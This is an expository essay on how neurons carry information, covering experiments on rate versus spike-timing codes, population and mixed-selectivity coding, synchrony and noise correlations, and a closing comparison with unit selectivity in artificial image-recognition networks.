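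To confirm this, Neiman and colleagues simulated a neuron that encoded information only in its firing rate. It fired about 100 times a second, its rate followed a stimulus with no frequencies above 20 hertz, and its intervals were very regular, with a standard deviation of about 0.44 milliseconds around a mean of 10. Jitter of just 1 millisecond significantly reduced the information. Each interval depends on two spikes, and each spike gets its own offset, so the standard deviation of the intervals rises to √(0.44² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.5 milliseconds. The small changes in rate are still there, but a decoder must detect them in intervals that are more than three times as variable.

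A negative result can also mislead. When the simulated stimulus was strong enough to lock spikes to particular moments, jitter of 2 milliseconds visibly blurred the pattern across repetitions, yet the standard information measure hardly changed. That measure reconstructs the stimulus with a linear filter, which more or less assumes a rate code. Experimenters also rarely measure the encoding window, so they can't confirm that their jitter was small enough to leave the spike counts unchanged. The jitter test reasonably describes how sensitive a recording is to noise, but it is poor evidence for either kind of code.

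### Ruling out codes that carry too little

A better test uses the animal's behavior. If a mouse can tell two pictures apart, its brain must have received enough information to do so, and any code that carries less can't be the one the brain uses. Jacobs, Fridman and colleagues (2009) used this reasoning in *Ruling out and ruling in neural codes* to test several codes in the mouse retina.

The comparison works only if the estimate for each code is an upper bound, meaning that no decoder could do better with that code. Nirenberg, one of the experimenters, lists the conditions in *Strategies for Finding Neural Codes*, a chapter about the experiment. The experimenter must decode from as many cells as the animal uses, in the same mixture of types, because a code that carries little information per cell may carry a lot across hundreds of cells. The decoder must have as much time as the animal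 and see the stimulus as many times. It must also be at least as good as the animal's brain, and since nobody knows how the brain decodes, the only safe choice is an optimal (Bayesian) decoder, which calculates the probability of each stimulus given the spikes.

The retina is one of the few places in the nervous system that allow all this, because everything the brain learns from the eye passes through one layer of output neurons, the ganglion cells. Signals flow from the retina to the brain with no feedback, so experimenters can take the retina out and record from it in a dish. They can change how many ganglion cells a picture stimulates by changing its size, and how much data they collect by changing the length and number of flashes.

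In the behavioural half of the experiment, a mouse in a pool swam towards two screens, one uniformly grey and the other showing a striped grating. A hidden platform under the grating was its only way out. Each picture flashed eight times for 300 milliseconds. Eight mice did the task with gratings of different fineness, and their performance fell from nearly perfect for broad stripes to chance for very fine ones. Jacobs and colleagues then showed the same pictures to retinas in a dish and recorded spikes from a population matched to the 300 to 360 ganglion cells that the picture would cover in the animal. They decoded these spikes three times, each time with a different assumption about the code.

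| Code | What the decoder uses | Result against the mice |
|---|---|---|
| Spike count | The number of spikes in each flash | Much worse (p far below 0.0001) |
| Spike timing | The time of each spike, treated as independent of the other spikes | Somewhat worse (p < 0.02) |
| Temporal correlation | The time of each spike and the gap since the same cell's previous spike | No significant difference (p > 0.3) |

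The mice chose correctly more than 70 per cent of the time for gratings of up to 0.4 cycles per degree of visual angle. The count decoder reached that accuracy only up to about 0.1, so the mice could see stripes four times as fine as a count of spikes would allow. Nirenberg concludes that mice can't be using this code. Counting over 50 or 100 milliseconds instead of the full 300 helped only slightly. The result also didn't depend on the exact number of cells, the balance between cells that respond to light and cells that respond to dark, or the decoder's assumptions about which gratings were likely.

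The argument is strong against the spike count, which fell far short, but weaker against the code labelled "spike timing", which fell just short. Despite its name, this code describes each cell by a rate that changes from moment to moment, and Nirenberg also calls it an "instantaneous rate" code. Its failure is therefore evidence against one kind of rate code. It still did better than the spike count, which shows that the mice need information carried by when spikes occur within the 300 milliseconds.

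The code that passed is only a candidate for the one the brain uses, because a p-value above 0.3 means only that the experiment detected no difference between the decoder's performance and the mice's, and many untested codes might do as well. All three decoders treated the ganglion cells as independent. Nirenberg cites several studies in which this assumption lost little information, but the experiment did not test codes that depend on correlations between cells.

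The bound's accuracy depends on how closely an isolated retina matches one in a living mouse, and *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports that the two differ. Many ganglion cells in a dish are silent most of the time, but in awake mice they generally have high baseline activity. If the living retina sends more information in its spike counts than the isolated one does, the bound for the count code is too low. The count code would probably still fail with a higher bound because the gap is so large, but the difference could matter for the code that narrowly failed.

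### Linking the signal to the choice

Upper bounds compare averages, and two codes can both carry enough information for the task. The animal's mistakes offer a more direct way to choose between them. If an animal relies on the delay before a neuron's first spike, it should tend to make errors on trials where that delay is misleading.

Intersection information is the part of the information about a stimulus in neural activity that is also reflected in the animal's choice on the same trial. Panzeri and colleagues describe several ways to measure it. One calculates, in bits, how much of the stimulus information in the activity is also reflected in the choice. A simpler one decodes the stimulus from the activity and counts the trials on which both the decoder and the animal were right.

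In a made-up example of how this separates readout from encoding, an animal judges 100 stimuli and gets 80 right. An experimenter decodes the same stimuli from one neuron, first using the delay before its first spike and then using its spike count.

| Decoder | Trials it gets right | Animal right when decoder is right | Animal right when decoder is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 80 of 100 | 74 of 80 | 6 of 20 |
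| Count | 80 of 100 | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 |

The delay and the count encode the stimulus equally well. But the animal is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not the count is right, as we would expect if the count had nothing to do with its choice. When the delay is wrong, the animal is usually wrong too.

Intersection information is still correlational. deCharms and Zador's imaginary neuron without an axon would be linked to the animal's choices just as strongly as its connected twin, because the two always fire alike. The measure can show that a signal behaves as it would if the brain used it, but not that the brain gets the signal from the recorded neuron.

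In *Complementary Contributions of Spike Timing and Spike Rate to Perceptual Decisions*, Zuo, Safaai and colleagues (2015) applied this kind of analysis to touch. Five rats felt a plate with their whiskers and turned left or right for a reward, depending on whether the plate was smooth or had grooves 1, 2 or 4 millimetres apart. They chose correctly about 77 per cent of the time. Electrodes recorded activity in the primary and secondary touch areas of the cortex, and a camera taking a picture every millisecond showed when the whiskers touched the plate. A typical touch lasted 44 milliseconds.

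Most earlier studies had measured timing information as the extra information that a finer time resolution gave beyond the spike count. Zuo and colleagues used templates to separate spike timing from spike count. A template assigns a weight to each moment after contact, and a spike train's score is the sum of the weights at its spike times. Their rate template had the same weight throughout, so its score was the number of spikes. The timing template had positive and negative weights that averaged zero, so its score depended on when spikes came and very little on how many there were. One neuron fired more at 5 to 10 milliseconds for the coarsest grooves, and more at 12 to 20 milliseconds for the smooth plate. Its timing scores for the textures were clearly different, even though its average rates were similar.

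Across the population, spike timing carried more information about texture than firing rate did. Together they carried about as much as the sum of what each carried alone, so their information overlapped little. When Zuo and colleagues shuffled spikes within windows as short as 2 milliseconds in the primary area or 5 milliseconds in the secondary area, the spikes lost a significant amount of information.

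The researchers then decoded the texture from a single neuron's response to one touch and checked whether the rat answered correctly on that trial. In the primary area, rats were correct more often when the decoded texture was right than when it was wrong, by 4.1 percentage points for rate, 7.6 for timing and 9.1 for both combined. The corresponding differences in the secondary area were 3.5, 5.2 and 7.2 points. These effects are small, but each comes from a single neuron among the many that respond to a touch.

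Zuo and colleagues also looked at touches on which a neuron's rate indicated one side and its timing the other. The rats chose the side that timing indicated on 59 per cent of these touches in the primary area and 63 per cent in the secondary area. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rat that ignored the neuron could also agree with timing more than half the time. Suppose timing is right on 60 per cent of such touches, simply because it carries more information. A rat that ignored the neuron and chose correctly 77 per cent of the time would still agree with timing on 0.6 × 0.77 + 0.4 × 0.23 of them, or about 55 per cent. The comparison of right and wrong decodings is better evidence because it doesn't have this problem.

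The rats also moved their own whiskers, which leaves another explanation open. Zuo and colleagues think the spike timing probably reflects how the whiskers moved over each texture. A good sweep across the plate could give many neurons clear timing signals and also help the rat in some other way. Timing would then be correlated with success even if the brain never used the timing.

In studies of touch in monkeys, by contrast, firing rate was more closely related to perception than spike timing was. The monkeys compared vibrations of 8 to 36 hertz on the skin. Many neurons in their primary touch cortex fired in step with each deflection of the skin, so a timing code was available. But Panzeri and colleagues report that in one of these studies, by Luna and colleagues, rates measured over several tens of milliseconds matched the monkeys' performance better than spike times measured to the millisecond.

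The conflict may be smaller than it looks. Luna and colleagues compared a decoder's average performance with the animals' average performance, and did not track individual trials. This comparison can count against a code that the brain reads imperfectly, because a decoder that reads it well will outperform the animal. The stimuli also differed. A steady vibration lasts long enough for a neuron to build up a useful spike count, whereas a whisker touch lasts less than 50 milliseconds. Zuo and colleagues suggest that monkeys might use timing for vibrations above 100 hertz. Comparing averages does not always favour rates, though. Engineer and colleagues also compared averages in a study of hearing, and found that spike times at a resolution of 10 milliseconds matched behaviour better than counts. Touch most likely has no single code, but nobody has settled this by running both analyses on the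 same animals and stimuli.

### Imposing a signal

Experimenters have to produce the neural activity themselves to get beyond correlation. In *Differences in sensitivity to neural timing among cortical areas*, Yang and Zador (2012) sent pairs of electrical pulses directly into the cortex of rats, bypassing the sense organs and the pathways from them to the cortex. The rats had to tell whether two nearby sites received their pulses at the same moment or slightly apart. The shortest gap they could detect was 1 millisecond in the whisker area and 15 milliseconds in the visual cortex. Panzeri and colleagues give a figure of 3 milliseconds for the auditory cortex. The visual limit is approximate, since an earlier conference abstract by Yang and Zador (2010) reports that rats succeeded at 15 milliseconds and failed at 5. Ranking the three areas by shortest detectable gap gives the same order as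 ranking them by encoding timescale.

Experience also affected the result. Rats with clipped whiskers were at first worse at detecting small gaps in the whisker area, but training partly restored the ability.

These experiments show that the rest of the brain can use timing differences of a few milliseconds, which had been seriously doubted, but not that it does so when a rat feels or hears something. The rats earned rewards for detecting gaps, so they had a strong incentive to learn to use any differences the pulses produced.

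Histed and Maunsell (2014) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Cortical neural populations can guide behavior by integrating inputs linearly, independent of synchrony*. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, to add small numbers of spikes to mouse cortex, and the mice had to detect the stimulation. The total number of added spikes predicted how well the mice did, and how the spikes were arranged in time made no difference. The mice behaved as if they added up all the input over about 100 milliseconds.

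This is surprising because single neurons have thresholds, so inputs that arrive together should be more effective than inputs that arrive apart. Histed and Maunsell explain it by background noise. Two weak inputs might fire a neuron in a silent network only if they coincide, but in a noisy network the neuron is always drifting near its threshold, so each weak input just makes a spike slightly more likely. If one input raises the chance of a spike by 1 percentage point, two raise it by a total of about 2 points, whether they arrive together or 50 milliseconds apart. Across 10,000 such neurons, either arrangement adds about 200 spikes.

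Both results can be true because the animals had different tasks. The mice only had to notice an input, so they could ignore its timing, but the rats earned rewards for noticing a gap, which required them to use timing. The stimulation also differed. The light added a few spikes to neurons that were already firing irregularly, the condition in which summation should work best, whereas the paired electrical pulses sent two sharp volleys to neighbouring groups of cells. The noise explanation applies to weak inputs and does not rule out an effect of timing when inputs are strong.

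But the task can't be the whole explanation. Panzeri and colleagues describe an experiment by Gill and colleagues in the olfactory bulb, the first stage of smell processing in the brain. It used holographic stimulation, which shapes light to reach chosen cells. The mice had to detect the stimulation, as in Histed and Maunsell's task, but here timing mattered. They detected stimulation of small groups of cells more easily when the cells fired within about 10 milliseconds of one another. The olfactory bulb may be more sensitive to synchrony than the cortex.

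Bagur, Bourg and colleagues (2025), in *A spatial code for temporal information is necessary for efficient sensory learning*, tested slower timing in the auditory cortex of mice. They designed pairs of light patterns to produce the same average firing in each neuron but in a different order or rhythm. In one pair, two spots on the cortex, A and B, each received 250 milliseconds of flashes, with A first in one pattern and B first in the other. In another pair, a single spot received flashes about 15 or 4 times a second, and the researchers adjusted the flash lengths to keep the overall firing rates nearly equal. They confirmed from recordings that a decoder using 10-millisecond bins could easily distinguish the patterns in each pair, while a decoder using only average rates barely could.

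The mice had to lick for one pattern and hold back for the other. When the patterns involved different spots, they reached 70 per cent accuracy after about 700 trials on average, and when the patterns differed in overall rate, they learned faster. When the patterns differed only in timing, none of the mice had learned the task after 2,500 trials. Bagur and colleagues continued training some mice for up to 6,000 trials. Two of seven reached about 60 per cent on the order task, where chance is 50 per cent, but none learned to distinguish the rhythms.

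Rats can detect a gap of 3 milliseconds in the auditory cortex, yet mice struggle to learn the order of two events 250 milliseconds apart. This may be because two groups of connected neurons influence each other when they are active at nearly the same time, which can change which neurons fire and how much. Later areas can then detect the difference in timing as a difference in firing rates, without keeping track of time. Bagur and colleagues separated A and B by 250 milliseconds in the mouse experiment partly to prevent this interaction, but the short gaps in the rat experiments would have allowed it. If the rats succeeded this way, timing mattered at the point of stimulation but perhaps not in later areas.

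Mice can learn to tell a sound from its time-reversed version. Bagur and colleagues recorded along the auditory pathway and found that the cortex is the first stage where differences in the slow temporal structure of sounds reliably appear as differences in which neurons fire. The same information can therefore be in a timing code at one stage and a rate code at the next, so a test at one stage is weak evidence about the other.

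The clearest experiment on a rate code is reported in *Cerebellar Purkinje cells control eye movements with a rapid rate code* (Payne, French and colleagues, 2019). It studied Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, in a region only two synapses away from the neurons that drive the eye muscles. Researchers had suspected that irregular firing in these cells affects movement independently of their firing rate. A plausible mechanism was that closely spaced spikes, which are more common in irregular trains, can temporarily weaken a synapse. Purkinje cells also fire unusually irregularly in mice with certain movement disorders.

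Payne and colleagues first analysed recordings from 120 cells in monkeys and 33 in mice. Averaged over trials, both firing rate and irregularity correlated with the speed of the animal's gaze, at 0.81 and −0.53 in monkeys. But the cells also fired more regularly when they fired faster, so the averages could not show whether the cells encode gaze in both ways. To separate the two, Payne and colleagues subtracted the average response from each trial and analysed what was left in steps of 50 milliseconds. An extra spike in one step was associated with a change in eye speed of about 0.1 degrees per second, while variations in irregularity did not predict eye speed.

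Payne and colleagues then controlled the cells directly with light. Each half-second train had a fixed number of pulses, at an average rate of 20 to 100 per second, with regular, moderately irregular or nearly random spacing. The eyes moved faster when there were more pulses. Once the researchers allowed for a small difference in how many spikes the trains produced, the spacing had no effect on average eye speed.

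Timing still mattered, because the eyes followed the individual pulses, even at 100 per second. The population's firing rate was most informative about eye movement when averaged over 3 to 5 milliseconds, and a single linear filter predicted eye speed from firing rate equally well for regular and irregular trains. Payne and colleagues call this a rapid rate code, though it would also count as a timing code if the rate were measured over half a second. Within the range it tested, the experiment rules out an additional effect of irregularity itself. It provides little evidence about the timing of spikes between cells, since the light made all the stimulated cells fire nearly together.

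### Silencing and removing tissue

Silencing an area is also a causal test. It can show whether a task depends on the area's signals, but it can't distinguish rate from timing because it removes both. In *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021) had mice compare the contrast of images and report their decision by turning a wheel. Activity related to the movement appeared across the whole upper surface of the cortex, so a decoder could have found a signal almost anywhere. But silencing biased the mice's choices only when it targeted the visual areas or one frontal area.

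How researchers disable a brain area can change what they conclude about its function, as Otchy and colleagues showed in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015). They studied Nif, a small area of the zebra finch brain that sends signals to HVC, which controls song. Temporarily silencing Nif severely disrupted the birds' songs, but after a permanent lesion, the songs recovered within days. The temporary disruption alone would suggest that Nif is essential for singing, but the recovery suggests that the birds can sing without it.

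Otchy and colleagues traced the difference to HVC. Sudden loss of input from Nif disturbed HVC's activity, which disrupted the song even though HVC could produce it without Nif. In the days after a lesion, HVC's activity returned towards normal, probably because its neurons adjusted to the missing input, and the song recovered with it. Similarly, temporarily silencing the motor cortex in rats disrupted a learned movement, but the movement recovered after a lesion there.

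Both methods can mislead. Temporary silencing can exaggerate an area's role by disrupting connected areas, and a lesion can hide a real role if the brain has time to compensate. In the finches, the recordings from HVC favoured the first explanation, but a difference between the two methods' results would not have settled the matter alone. Stimulation can also mislead, because it can put connected areas into states they would never reach naturally.

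### An answer that depends on the system

The part of the signal that the brain used varied with the area, the task and the timescale, sometimes within a single sense. In the retina, a spike count was not enough, and rat touch is hard to explain without timing. But coarse rates were the better match in monkey touch, total spike counts explained detection in mouse cortex, and the eye-movement system responded to rates, though very fast ones. Panzeri and colleagues conclude from three decades of work that precise timing is part of the neural code at every stage, from the firing of a neuron to the animal's behaviour. This is fair as a statement about what occurs somewhere in the nervous system, but it goes too far as a general rule.

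Most evidence for spike timing in natural behaviour is still observational, and Zuo and colleagues explain why rat touch is hard to test causally. An experimenter would have to replace the real texture with a virtual one, to keep natural spikes from mixing with artificial ones, and deliver each artificial pattern exactly when the rat's whisker movement led it to expect a touch. A more practical approach is to interfere with the circuits that keep spikes precise. Panzeri and colleagues cite a study by Vecchia and colleagues in which neurons in a deep layer of the whisker cortex controlled the encoding timescale through inhibitory cells. Activity in that layer also affected how quickly the animals responded in a texture task. This links the control of timing to behaviour, but changing a whole layer's activity may alter much more than the precision of its spikes.

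## Is information carried by single neurons, by populations or by relations between neurons?

The experiments on rate and timing leave open how many neurons an explanation should consider together. In 1972 the British vision scientist Horace Barlow argued for considering them one at a time in *Single Units and Sensation*, which opens with five "dogmas", quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*. The first is that the nervous system is best understood through the interaction of individual cells. The second is that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. The third is that each sensory neuron has a trigger feature, the pattern that makes it fire, and that experience and development match these features to patterns that recur in the world. The fourth is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection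 of high-level neurons, each of which represents something about as complex as what a word stands for. The fifth is that a high firing rate in such a neuron means high certainty that its trigger feature is present.

Barlow claimed roughly that a neuron's firing has a meaning a physiologist can state without mentioning any other neuron, not that one cell is enough for each percept. Later work gave his view some causal support. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which stimulating, silencing or damaging face-selective parts of the brain affected how animals or people perceived faces.

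David Marr, a theorist of vision, agreed with Barlow that nothing else in the brain is looking at what the cells do. But he objected that a description of cells leaves out the computational theory, an account of what problem the cells solve and why. This objection is fair, but it applies equally to a description of a million cells.

### The population vector

Broad tuning is a more specific problem for Barlow's view. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and two colleagues recorded from the arm area of the motor cortex while monkeys reached from a central button to one of eight others, each 12.5 centimetres away in a different direction. Of 282 neurons, 224 fitted a simple tuning curve:

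rate = b + k cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, b is a baseline rate and k is the depth of the tuning. A cosine changes slowly, so these cells changed their firing for movements in almost any direction. The researchers found no sharply tuned cells, even though monkeys reach very precisely.

A single cell of this kind is ambiguous. If b is 20 spikes a second, k is 10 and the preferred direction is 90 degrees, a rate of 25 fits a movement at 30 degrees and also one at 150. The population vector removes the ambiguity. Each cell contributes an arrow along its preferred direction, with a length equal to its rate minus its baseline, and the arrow turns round if that number is negative. The sum of the arrows is the estimate. For four such cells and a movement at 30 degrees:

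| Preferred direction | Rate | Rate minus baseline | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 28.7 | 8.7 | (8.7, 0) |
| 90° | 25.0 | 5.0 | (0, 5) |
| 180° | 11.3 | −8.7 | (8.7, 0) |
| 270° | 15.0 | −5.0 | (0, 5) |

The arrows add up to about (17.3, 10), which points at 30 degrees. In the monkeys, the true direction of movement generally fell within a 95 per cent confidence cone around the population vector. When the animals had to wait before reaching, the vector pointed towards the coming movement during the wait.

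The method depends on preferred directions that cover the space evenly. Without the 270-degree cell, the sum is (17.3, 5) and the estimate changes to 16 degrees. A decoder with adjusted weights could correct this, so the experiment shows that direction can be recovered from the population, but not that the brain recovers it by adding vectors.

It also doesn't show that the cells encode direction. In 1988 Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi pointed out that cells that encode what the muscles are doing would produce the same curves. Suppose a muscle shortens by 0.3 centimetres for every centimetre the hand moves forwards, and not at all when the hand moves sideways. At a hand speed of 20 centimetres a second, the muscle shortens at 6 centimetres a second for a forward movement, at 3 for a movement 60 degrees away and at 0 for a sideways one. For a movement at an angle θ from forward, it shortens at 6 cos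 θ. A cell whose firing rate followed the muscle's speed would have a perfect cosine tuning curve for hand direction.

Todorov argued in *Direct cortical control of muscle activation in voluntary arm movements* (2000) that the motor cortex's output would correlate with the movement of the hand even if the cortex did nothing except activate muscles. The force a muscle produces depends on its length and on how fast it is shortening, so the cortex has to compensate for the arm's position and velocity to get the force it needs. Todorov applied this to a finding about curved movements, where the population vector led the hand by about 100 milliseconds on tight curves and 30 on gentle ones. Other researchers had read the difference as a sign that the cortex is more involved in sharply curved movements, but Todorov derived it from the arm's inertia, viscosity and stiffness. Researchers who had recorded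 the effect replied that the model was too simple because it treated a jointed arm as a single beam.

Experimenters can separate movement direction from muscle speed by changing the arm's posture, which alters what each muscle does but leaves directions in space unchanged. Kakei, Hoffman and Strick did this for wrist movements in 1999 and found that some cells in the motor cortex followed the muscles and others followed direction. Recording and combining more neurons in the original task would not have settled the matter, because direction and muscle speed varied together in that task.

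### Mixed selectivity

Neurons in the prefrontal cortex are even harder to label because they often respond to combinations of the task, the stimulus and the upcoming choice, a property called mixed selectivity. A made-up example with two tasks and two pictures shows why these neurons can matter even when each looks useless on its own.

| Condition | Picture cell (spikes) | Mixed cell (spikes) |
|---|---|---|
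| Task A, picture 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Task A, picture 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Task B, picture 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Task B, picture 2 | 2 | 10 |

Each cell averages 6 spikes in both tasks, so neither alone gives any information about the task. Together they identify it, because their counts match in task A and differ in task B.

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, found the same thing in recordings from monkeys remembering sequences of objects. They altered the data to eliminate single cells' selectivity for one aspect of the task and could still decode that aspect from the population.

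Mixed cells also extend what a receiving neuron can compute. Suppose its inputs are a cell that responds only to the task and a cell that responds only to the picture. Whatever weights it gives them, its total input for A1 and B2 together equals its total for A2 and B1 together, because each pair contains both tasks and both pictures once. So it can't respond to A1 and B2 while ignoring A2 and B1. Adding the mixed cell as an input makes this possible. Rigotti and colleagues measured this richness as the number of dimensions in the population's activity, and found that it collapsed on trials where the monkeys made errors, which connects it to behaviour, though only by correlation.

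Neurons that mix variables might still fall into a few types. Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, tested this in the posterior parietal cortex of rats making decisions from sights and sounds. Task variables and response patterns over time were spread randomly across neurons, with no sign of categories. The population's activity also varied along different dimensions during the decision and during the movement. But this may not hold elsewhere. In later recordings from a parietal area of macaques, the population's decision signal came from a small subset of neurons whose response fields overlapped the choice targets. An analysis of the whole population would miss such a subset unless the experimenters already suspected it existed.

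### Computation by a population over time

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), tried to explain how a population of neurons performs a computation, as well as decode its result. Two macaques watched a cloud of coloured, moving dots, and a cue told them whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour by looking at one of two targets. The researchers recorded 388 responses from single neurons and 1,014 from small clusters in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps direct gaze. Individual responses mixed information about choice, context, motion and colour.

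Mante and colleagues treated the activity of all the units at one moment as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. They used regression to find an axis in that space for each of the four variables. Projecting the activity onto these axes separated the signals. As a monkey decided, the point moved gradually along the choice axis, while the dots moved it away from the choice axis, along the motion and colour axes.

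Irrelevant evidence also displaced the activity. Strong motion on a colour trial displaced it further than medium motion did on a motion trial, yet only the medium motion had much effect on the choice. This is hard to reconcile with the common view that the brain filters out irrelevant input before it reaches the prefrontal cortex.

To see how an input could affect the choice in one context but not the other, the researchers trained an artificial recurrent network, whose units feed back to one another, on a similar task. In the trained network, the states that persist without input form a line with the two choices at its ends. An input pushes the state off this line, and the state then returns to it along a path at right angles to a context-dependent "selection vector".

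In a two-dimensional version, the line is the horizontal axis and the state starts at (0, 0). A motion input moves the state to (1, 1) and a colour input moves it to (1, −1), so both inputs have a projection of 1 onto the choice axis. On motion trials, the selection vector points along (1, 1). After the motion input, the state slides from (1, 1) to (2, 0), which moves the network towards a choice. After the colour input, it slides from (1, −1) back to (0, 0). On colour trials, the selection vector points along (1, −1) and the outcomes swap. Someone who measured only the projection onto the choice axis would predict the same effect in all four cases.

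The network reproduced the main features of the recordings, but it is only one candidate mechanism. Its motion and colour signals lasted as long as the dots did, whereas the monkeys' faded earlier, and the colour results from one monkey were ambiguous. The researchers recorded most units in separate sessions, so the trajectories are averages that can't show how the units varied together on a single trial. Using a newer method, Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) found more complicated dynamics in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, with evidence first accumulating along a roughly straight path and the activity then rotating.

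Single-cell tuning is still a useful concept. In 2025 Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues jointly inferred the state of a population in the premotor cortex and each neuron's tuning to that state. A neuron can have a tuning curve for an internal variable, such as progress towards a choice, much as a visual neuron has one for the orientation of a bar.

### Synchrony and the binding problem

Population codes can be ambiguous when a scene contains several objects. A red square beside a green circle activates cells for red, green, squares and circles, and so does a green square beside a red circle. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem. Charles Gray and Wolf Singer argued that cells responding to the same object fire in synchrony, which indicates that their features belong together. If so, the relation between two spike trains carries information that neither train contains on its own.

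Their best-known evidence, from 1989, came from cells in the cat's visual cortex that responded to separate parts of the visual field. When one long bar swept across both parts, the cells' rhythmic firing synchronised. Two shorter bars moving in the same direction produced weaker synchrony, and two moving in opposite directions produced none.

In a 1999 critique, Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon argued that synchrony could at most label a solution to the binding problem, because something must work out which features belong together before the right cells can synchronise. They also objected that much of the evidence came from early visual areas, although grouping often depends on information about whole objects. Finally, they doubted that a cortical neuron could detect the label. A cell with 1,000 active, independent inputs, each firing 20 times a second, receives about 20 spikes every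 millisecond, and this number typically varies by four or five by chance, so five synchronised spikes would hardly stand out.

Later tests mostly went against the proposal. Thiele and Stoner (2003) used overlapping gratings that people see either as one moving pattern or as two surfaces sliding past each other, and found that synchrony in the motion area MT did not differ between the two cases. Palanca and DeAngelis (2005) used partly hidden objects and found that spike synchrony in MT depended little on whether features belonged together. Synchrony has not held up as a general solution to the binding problem, but it may still affect how well signals travel, as the stimulation experiments in the olfactory bulb suggest.

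### Do correlations add information?

Neurons can also vary together without precise synchrony. If two cells both tend to fire more than usual on the same trials, although the stimulus hasn't changed, they have a noise correlation. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome argued in 1994 that even weak correlations limit what a population can tell the brain. If N neurons each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation c, the variance of their average is

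σ² [c + (1 − c)/N]

With a correlation of 0.1, this never falls below 0.1σ², so a million such neurons are no better than ten independent ones.

The calculation assumes that the readout averages cells which all respond to the stimulus in the same way. Other arrangements give different answers. Take two neurons whose spike counts each have a variance of 1, and let the best possible weighted sum of the two counts distinguish two equally likely stimuli:

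| Change in average count between the stimuli | Correct without correlation | Correct with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both neurons rise by 1 | 76% | 72% |
| One rises by 1, the other falls by 1 | 76% | 84% |
| One rises by 1, the other stays the same | 69% | 72% |

When the neurons respond in opposite ways, the readout subtracts one count from the other and the shared noise cancels. In the last row, a neuron that doesn't respond to the difference between the stimuli still improves the readout, because its count reveals part of the other neuron's noise. The average correlation in a population is therefore a poor indicator of how much information the population carries.

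Nogueira, Peltier and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying the most influential features of neural population responses for information encoding*, asked which statistics do matter. For a linear decoder and noise that doesn't depend on the stimulus, the expected accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

d′ = |Δμ| × √(Σ cos²θᵢ / σᵢ²)

The vector Δμ joins the average responses to the two stimuli, and the researchers call its length the population signal. The other factor, the projected precision, depends on the noise variance σᵢ² along each principal axis of the noise and on the angle θᵢ between that axis and Δμ. The first two rows of the table have the same population signal, √2, but their projected precisions with the correlation are 0.82 and 1.41.

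Nogueira and colleagues tested the formula on recordings of 2 to about 50 units from four macaques, taken in MT during motion tasks and in the prefrontal cortex during an attention task. They resampled the trials many times, which made each statistic fluctuate by chance. Across all the samples, higher average correlations were associated with slightly worse decoding, and in two monkeys higher overall activity was associated with better decoding. Both effects largely vanished when they kept only samples in which population signal and projected precision stayed near their medians. In one monkey, decoding performance changed by 5.83 per cent when only population signal fluctuated, and by 3.21 per cent when only projected precision did.

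That part of the result follows almost mathematically from the researchers' definition of information as the accuracy of a linear decoder. More surprisingly, population signal and projected precision also predicted how often the monkeys answered correctly or how quickly they responded, while average correlation and overall activity were weakly or inconsistently related to performance. The researchers suggest that the brain's readout is close to optimal, but the correlations they found with behaviour were weak, and a good but suboptimal readout might well produce the same pattern.

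### The same sequence in artificial vision networks

Image-recognition researchers had a similar argument over a few years in the 2010s, and it shaped how interpretability researchers think about neurons. Hu and colleagues recount that Zeiler and Fergus's visualisations in 2014 showed units responding to simple patterns in early layers and complex ones in later layers. These units, and the object detectors that other researchers found, seemed to have individual meanings, like Barlow's cells.

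Morcos and colleagues (2018) tested whether such units were the important ones. They measured a unit's class selectivity as the difference between its average activation for the class that activates it most and its average for all other classes, divided by the sum of the two averages. A unit that averages 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then disabled units and found that selectivity did not predict how much a unit contributed to the network's accuracy on new images.

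How important a unit appears can depend on whether accuracy is measured overall or for each class. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) contrasts this study with one by Zhou and colleagues, who also removed individual units but measured accuracy for each class separately, and found that accuracy on particular classes depended mostly on a few units. Suppose a network sorts images into 1,000 equally common classes, and removing one unit cuts its accuracy on one class from 80 to 30 per cent. If accuracy on the other classes stays the same, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points.

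Bau and colleagues (2020) showed that manipulating interpretable units could have large, specific effects. In a scene classifier, removing the 20 most important units for a class from a late layer of 512 brought recognition of that class close to chance. In an image-generating network, switching on a small set of door units could add a door to a building but not to the sky. Even in these experiments, the unit of explanation was usually a small group of neurons, and the group's effect depended on the rest of the network.

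Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, searched 35 trained vision networks for units that prefer faces, bodies or scenes, using the same images that neuroscientists use to find such regions in people. They found these units in every network, but the units' responses to 515 natural photographs did not match those of the brain regions. After correction for measurement noise, the face area's responses correlated at 0.98 between people, and the best network's face units fell short of that by 0.32. A preference for faces is therefore compatible with many different patterns of response to individual images.

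Dipani and Ratan Murty also removed the selective units and used the rest of the layer to predict human brain responses. The predictions were almost as accurate as before, while predictions from the selective units alone were much worse. Hu and colleagues cite this result alongside Morcos and colleagues as evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance for the task. That claim goes further than the result supports, because the experiment measured how well the networks predicted brain activity, not how well they recognised images.

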